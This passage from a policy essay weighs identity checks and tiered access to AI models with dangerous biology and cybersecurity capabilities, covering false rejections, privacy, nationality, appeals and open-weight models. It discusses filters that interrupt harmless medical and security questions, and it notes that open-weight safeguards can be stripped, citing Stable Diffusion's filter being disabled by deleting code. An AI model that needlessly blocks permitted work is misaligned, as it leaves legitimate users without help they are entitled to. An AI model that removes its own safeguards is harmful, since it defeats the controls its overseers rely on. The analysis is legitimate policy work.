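Suppose 10,000 legitimate users and ten attackers apply to a programme. A lenient review admits 9,500 of the legitimate users and four of the attackers, while a strict review admits 7,000 legitimate users and two attackers. The strict review keeps out two more attackers and 2,500 more legitimate users. In biology, that might be reasonable if either of those attackers could cause an epidemic. In cybersecurity, it could well backfire, because some of the 2,500 would have found and fixed weaknesses that many other attackers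 could use.

Developers can improve this exchange by restricting less. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Fable 5 angered AI researchers by sending questions about biological and chemical research and cybersecurity to an older model. Anthropic later made the filters more precise. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that they interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often, and that users of its programming tool see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. Fewer needless interruptions give ordinary users less reason to hand over a passport. Fable 5.1 still sent professional life-sciences research to a weaker model, so those researchers had to apply for Mythos or accept the weaker answers.

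### Privacy

Applicants give up private information, including proof of identity. A company called Persona holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic, which can look at them when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data and shares it only with its fraud-prevention partners or when the law requires it. Anyone who stole such records would still get a list of people with access to powerful hacking tools.

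The other concern is the confidentiality of the work itself. Thirty days of prompts could contain an unpublished discovery or the details of a hospital's weak points. Anthropic addresses this with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which automatically monitors data that stays in the customer's own storage. By default, the customer also does any human review. This protects confidential work well, but it relies on the customer to investigate its own staff, which could work against a rogue employee but not if the organisation itself is the threat.

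### Unequal treatment

Nationality is a poor guide to intent. Even if graduates from a certain country were 100 times as likely as other STEM graduates to attempt an attack, only three in every million would attempt one in a given year. American pathogen laboratories still bar citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents.

AI providers have other reasons for treating countries differently. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organisation's legal environment among the grounds for refusal, along with the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to give access. A government might force a company to hand over its account even if the staff are honest. This justifies considering where an organisation operates, but not its employees' nationalities. The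 list also includes caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A later version of the page, which also covers Mythos 5.2, omits these grounds, so refused applicants now have less information about why they were refused.

Government decisions can exclude people too. In September 2026 Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access abroad. Hospital security teams in other countries may need the model as much as American ones do.

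Independent and poorer researchers face different obstacles. Anthropic lets individuals, including bug bounty hunters and people who maintain free software, apply for its lowest cybersecurity tier. But they need a paid plan, and they can't apply for the higher tiers however skilled they are. OpenAI's special-access programme for life scientists excludes anyone whose institution has no contract with the company. Providers can reply that lone applicants have no employer to supervise them and be held responsible. Providers could partly make up for this by accepting references from established researchers, or by letting a university or professional body sponsor people who work alone.

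Whether someone has to ask permission also depends on their field. A historian can use the full public model without explaining herself, but a virologist has to apply. Some virologists may stop asking certain questions or avoid a topic because they don't want to appear on a list. Self-censorship is hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record, but providers could survey people who began an application and gave up.

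### Appeals and suspicion based on ability

Anthropic lets people retry a failed identity check and has an appeal form for those who think they were wrongly banned. Applicants it rejects for the cybersecurity programme can reapply after seven days. That helps someone who forgot a document but not someone Anthropic has misjudged, because the same company decides again and gives itself sole discretion to withdraw access later.

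A provider has some reason to be vague about why it made a decision against a user, because an attacker could learn from a detailed explanation what to fix. An independent reviewer could see the full reasons and overturn bad decisions without making those reasons public. The burden of review would be small compared with the harm a wrong decision could do to someone whose job comes to depend on the model.

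The most fundamental objection to checking users is that it can make people suspects because of what they are able to do. A biologist has done nothing wrong by learning to grow viruses, and the base-rate calculation shows that this skill reveals little about intent. One reply is that societies already license pilots and pharmacists without accusing them of anything. The comparison holds if a provider applies the same rule to everyone who wants a dangerous capability, but not if it uses people's qualifications to score them as threats. A user's ability is a good reason to secure the account carefully and monitor use of the most dangerous functions, but not to treat the user as a suspect.

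### Openly released models

All these checks depend on the provider keeping control of the model. Anderljung and Hazell explain that restricting users generally requires that people access the model through the developer's service. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

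The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its users or take the model back, as Zhang emphasises. A developer could ask for identification before a download, but a single person who passed the check could give copies to others.

Checks on closed models therefore delay misuse, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind open models are. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the gap is six months to a year. If that gap still holds, an open model about as capable as Mythos 5.2 would appear between May and November 2027. The gap may be smaller for some dangerous skills. When OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology.

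During that time, software companies can fix weaknesses and governments can prepare. Checks at other points still apply to people who use open models. Anderljung and Hazell note that controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention focus mainly on access to dangerous chemicals and their ingredients, and a supplier can refuse a suspicious buyer no matter which model gave the advice. There are far fewer such opportunities to stop a cyberattack, because the attacker may not need to buy anything more unusual than a computer.
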